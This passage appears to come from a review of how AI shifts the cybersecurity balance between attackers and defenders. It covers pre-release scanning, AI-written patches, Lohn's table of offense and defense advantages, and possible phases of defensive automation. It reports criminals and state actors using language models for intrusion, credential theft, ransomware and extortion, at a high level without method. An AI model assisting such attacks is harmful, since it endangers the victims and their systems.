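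Defenders can offset this by scanning code before they release it. A flaw caught then needs no disclosure, and users don't have to install a patch. This makes Garfinkel and Dafoe's single-round model more realistic, along with their prediction that heavy investment helps the defender. Large companies that already run AI scans on every code change can get this benefit now, but scanning before release doesn't help with code already in old routers and hospital equipment.

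### AI in real attacks

Criminals and governments were using AI in attacks by the summer of 2025. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) describes several cases. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to write commands for exploring a victim's system and stealing data. In August, Anthropic reported stopping a criminal who had used Claude to scout networks, break into them and collect passwords. The criminal also used Claude to choose which data to steal, decide how much money to demand and help write the extortion messages. Another person used Claude to create and market ransomware. In September, the security company Check Point described hackers using a tool called HexStrike-AI to build agents that could scan for weaknesses, exploit them and remain inside a network.

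These cases show that AI can make attackers more productive at almost every stage of an attack, but they are weaker evidence that attackers use AI to discover new flaws. A patch would not have stopped the malware from writing its commands or the criminal from using a stolen password.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reviewed both research and reported attacks more systematically. They found that most AI attacks on software had taken place only in research settings, while attacks on people, such as deceptive emails and faked voices, were already happening on a large scale. They cite studies reporting that social engineering (tricking people into giving access) had risen by 135% since ChatGPT came into use, and voice phishing by 260%. Those figures don't show how much of the increase ChatGPT caused.

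The review predates Anthropic's tests of Mythos on published patches and the OCaml case, so the gap between research and real attacks on software may have narrowed. But most breaches still don't begin with an exploited vulnerability, and AI is making some of the other methods easier too.

### Who gains, and when

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that there is one answer. Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature that defenders have an advantage and nine that attackers do, then considered how AI might affect each. The rows below list the arguments in order, and the two in each row are not a matched pair.

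| Advantages of defenders | Advantages of attackers |
|---|---|
| They control the systems on which an attack takes place | They need only one success |
| They can build systems that keep working after an attack | They choose the victim |
| They can watch their own networks | They choose the time |
| They can place computing resources where they need them | They choose the goal |
| An attacker has to get through every layer of defense | Targets are easy to find |
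| There are more defenders than attackers | Defenses have to work reliably |
| An attack takes time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| An attack risks escalating a conflict | Organizations share the same kinds of weakness |
| Attackers have to work outside the law | A failure can spread between connected systems |

Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. The balance also depends on who has the AI. Lohn distinguishes a future in which developers control access to the strongest systems from one in which copies spread freely. In the race model, restricted access lets defenders search faster than attackers for a while. Anthropic tried to create such a lead by offering Mythos to selected organizations first. The value of that lead depends on how much those organizations can fix before others have similar models.

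AI-written patches affect only part of this list. They help defenders use their control over the code, but do little about bureaucracy or the need for reliability, which are among the reasons a bank tests an update for weeks. Defenders need reliability more than attackers do, because a patch that crashes may shut down a hospital, while an attacker can retry an exploit that crashes.

Guo and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term, but say the balance could eventually favor defenders if companies and governments make a coordinated effort. They were concerned partly because defenders were not yet widely using AI for triage and repair. That has since changed, as Patch the Planet alone has produced hundreds of patches that maintainers accepted. Their recommendation that defenders get early access to new models has also been partly adopted.

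Anthropic and Mozilla's optimism about the long run is compatible with this forecast. Mozilla's argument that software contains a finite number of flaws resembles the right-hand side of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where defenders have found nearly all of them. Guo and colleagues describe the period before that point. Companies that sell or benefit from AI scanning have an incentive to emphasize the long run, but that doesn't make them wrong. Mozilla, with its large staff and automatic updates, can also get there much sooner than most.

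The main disagreement is over whether most software will ever reach that point. Defenders would have to find flaws faster than developers add them, and protect users before attackers find the same flaws. Neither is certain, even with much better models, because stronger models also help attackers search faster, and installing patches still depends on people and equipment that AI may not speed up.

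Schneier, Adkins and Evron were more alarmed about the near term. They wrote that the balance already favored attackers and that AI threatened to tip it "completely". They also described four overlapping phases through which defense might improve, but they called this speculation.

The first makes individual researchers more productive, as earlier tools did for people who study software without its source code. In the second, organizations turn the search for flaws into a routine operation called "VulnOps". Both raise the defenders' search rate, but in the race model a higher search rate alone made only a modest difference when attackers were also fast.

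In the third phase, developers automatically find and repair flaws in software before releasing it. This would reduce the supply of new flaws and avoid the patch gap. Some companies have started doing this. The approach depends on correct patches, because nobody outside the company will have checked them.

In the fourth phase, an organization's own AI agents would find and patch flaws in the software it runs, including other companies' products, without waiting for the vendor. This could cut the delay in installing fixes from months to days. It could also lower the quality of the patches, since the customer often lacks the vendor's source code, tests and knowledge of how the product should behave. Schneier, Adkins and Evron also raise questions about compatibility and legal liability. A hospital might be able to fix a scanner whose manufacturer had gone out of business, but if the patch made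 the scanner fail, the hospital would have no vendor to turn to.
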